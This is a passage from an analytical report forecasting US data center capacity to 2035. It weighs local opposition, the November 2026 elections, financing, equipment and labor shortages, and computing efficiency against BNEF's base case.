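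Some data centers go ahead despite local opposition. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it. Developers have also started to challenge local refusals in court and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

### The November elections

The elections of November 3, 2026, made statewide restrictions on data centers more likely. Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that voters also approved dozens of local measures against them.

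Of the 34 governors whose victories were clear by November 4, 12 support a ban or moratorium on data centers and another 20 support some form of regulation. Incoming governors in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico have called for pauses or conditions on development, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). In Virginia and Pennsylvania, winning candidates favored regulation more often than a moratorium.

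Texas matters most for the forecast because of its large pipeline of planned projects. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged her opponent, Greg Abbott, to halt development until the legislature could pass restrictions. Abbott's audit covers up to 300 projects, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026), but it does not cover many others.

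Few of these promises had become policy by early December, and the newly elected governors had not yet taken office. Wisconsin Governor-elect David Crowley supports a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, but he was still discussing what to propose. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, the only winning Republican in the group of 12, has proposed including a temporary pause in the state's 2027 budget. Some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium, but President Trump supports the industry and could veto one.

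A short pause in construction would have little effect on data center capacity in 2035. If the country adds about 15 GW a year, and states with a third of the planned growth stopped all construction for a year with none of it moving elsewhere, the 2035 total would fall by 5 GW. If those states instead permanently halved their growth, it would fall by about 25 GW. Lasting restrictions in a few large states are a much greater risk to the forecast than moratoriums like New York's.

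### Money

The country's largest technology companies have continued to increase their spending. By October, Heatmap expected them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, compared with the $700 billion that Latitude Media reported for the four hyperscalers in July, though Heatmap may have counted a wider group. BNEF's Mark Daly said capital is flowing into the sector and the pipeline is growing because developers want these projects built.

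Skeptics doubt that AI will earn enough to justify this spending. Inside Climate News pointed out in July that AI companies will need hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and cited a report that OpenAI was on track to miss its advertising target by about 90%. Advertising is only one of OpenAI's sources of income, so the expected shortfall is weak evidence about the industry.

Investors became more worried in the autumn. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy stock index, fell 5.5%. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the drop to concerns about financing, returns on AI spending and the effect of the elections on data center construction. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

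By early December, no clear case had emerged of a developer canceling a US data center because of the fall in share prices. Christian (2026) reported in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* that many projects were falling through, but that was in October, before the sharpest drop. Weaker share prices would also take time to affect construction, because developers rarely abandon buildings that are already paid for and partly built.

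Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction with profits from their other businesses. Most other developers have to borrow, and they account for about three quarters of the growth in BNEF's base case. If nervous lenders charge 9% instead of 7% on a $10 billion loan for a campus, the developer pays another $200 million a year, which it has to recover from tenants. If those tenants are AI companies that are cutting their budgets, the developer may not get the loan.

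A loss of confidence in AI is probably the most serious risk to the forecast, because it would hurt many projects at once. A developer who faces opposition in one county can move to the next, but a shortage of money or tenants affects every location. BNEF's completion rates would be little help in predicting such a downturn, since they are based on past projects, many of them from a period of rapid growth.

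### Equipment and labor

Developers wait 128–144 weeks (about two and a half years) for large transformers and 45–80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects circuits. These figures come from a vendor's blog post, Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, so they are only a rough guide. A developer that orders a transformer early can wait for it while securing land and permits, which takes even hyperscalers three years. The wait is a bigger problem for developers who order late or find during construction that they need more equipment.

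Introl also cites a shortage of 439,000 workers, but that figure is for the whole construction industry. Data centers need many electricians, and a gigawatt campus in a rural county may have to bring most of them from elsewhere. Large projects in the same region compete for the same crews.

Shortages like these have already delayed many projects. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the 140 projects due that year, which total 16 GW, would be delayed. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Axios described the figures as worldwide, so the US share is smaller.

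In July, the energy intelligence firm Currence published an estimate of how much data center capacity would be late. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gives its figures as 16 GW due in 2026, 11 GW with no visible progress and 30–50% likely to be late. Sightline published the same figures five months earlier. Currence probably used the same data, so its estimate is not independent evidence and may not reflect what developers built in the first half of the year.

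Currence also found that more than a quarter of the capacity expected in 2025 missed its completion date. Yet US capacity at the end of that year was 16% higher than BNEF had forecast. Late projects add to the following year's total instead, so delays reduce annual growth only while they are getting longer. If 16 GW is due every year and 40% of it opens a year late, then each year 9.6 GW opens on time and 6.4 GW arrives from the year before, for a total of 16 GW.

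BNEF's forecast also allows more time for construction than Sightline's, with average construction times of well over two years compared with 12 to 18 months. Many projects could miss their developers' announced dates and still open when BNEF expects.

### More efficient computing

AI could also need less electricity than expected if computing becomes more efficient. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. At that rate, a billion requests a day would use about 0.09 TWh a year, less than 0.04% of what US data centers used in 2025. Most of the electricity goes to other work, including heavier AI tasks such as training models, making video and running agents for hours.

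The usual counter-argument is the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power had more uses. Similarly, if the energy per AI task falls by half and people run three times as many tasks, electricity use rises by 50%.

So far, AI computing has grown much faster than its efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that computing per watt improves by about 43% a year, but the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so new chips need more electricity every year. BNEF thought in April 2025 that efficiency might slow demand, but it has since more than doubled its forecast for 2035.

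The forecast requires a large increase in demand for AI computing. If AI takes half of the 194 GW, its capacity would grow about fivefold from the roughly 19 GW of AI chips estimated for the United States at the end of 2025. If computing per watt also rises 43% a year, the United States would have about 180 times as much AI computing in 2035, which is growth of 68% a year. Chip sales have recently grown much faster than that, but demand would have to keep up with 68% annual growth for a decade.

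If demand for AI computing instead grew by only 43% a year, better efficiency would offset that growth and AI data centers would need no additional power. Companies could then reach the forecast only by building far more data centers for other purposes. Efficiency is therefore a risk to the forecast for the 2030s, but it would reduce construction only if AI use grew much more slowly than it has so far.

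### The case for faster construction

Forecasters have recently underestimated construction more often than they have overestimated it. Over ten months, 451 Research raised its forecast for 2030 from 117 GW to 167 GW (in December 2025) and then to 183 GW, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). If BNEF's forecast for 2035 were as far below the actual figure as its forecast for the end of 2025 was, the United States would have about 225 GW in 2035.

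No full count of the capacity opened in 2026 was available by early December. In the base case, developers would add about 9 GW in 2026 if capacity grew by the same percentage every year until 2030, or about 14 GW if it grew by the same number of gigawatts. 451 Research forecast that data centers would need 82.3 GW from the grid in 2026, about 18 GW more than in 2025. That increase is about 13 GW when scaled down to BNEF's narrower count, close to the 14 GW figure.

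SemiAnalysis barely changed its forecast for the end of 2026 during the first half of the year, which also suggests that projects near completion were mostly on schedule. Neither firm's figure counts finished buildings, but the two figures together give little sign that construction was falling behind the base case.

Texas could also exceed the forecast if its new government does not restrict construction. 451 Research expects data centers there to need 28 GW from the grid by 2030. That is about 20 GW on BNEF's scale, nearly as much as the 22 to 27 GW that BNEF's forecast implies for ERCOT in 2035.

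Future announcements could raise the national total further. If hyperscalers build at their usual pace, projects they announce over almost the next four years would open by the end of 2035. If companies announced another 101 GW in that time and finished 30% of it by 2035, they would add about 30 GW. That would more than offset the 26 GW lost if half of the first-time developers' expected capacity arrived too late, unless BNEF's base case already includes such projects.
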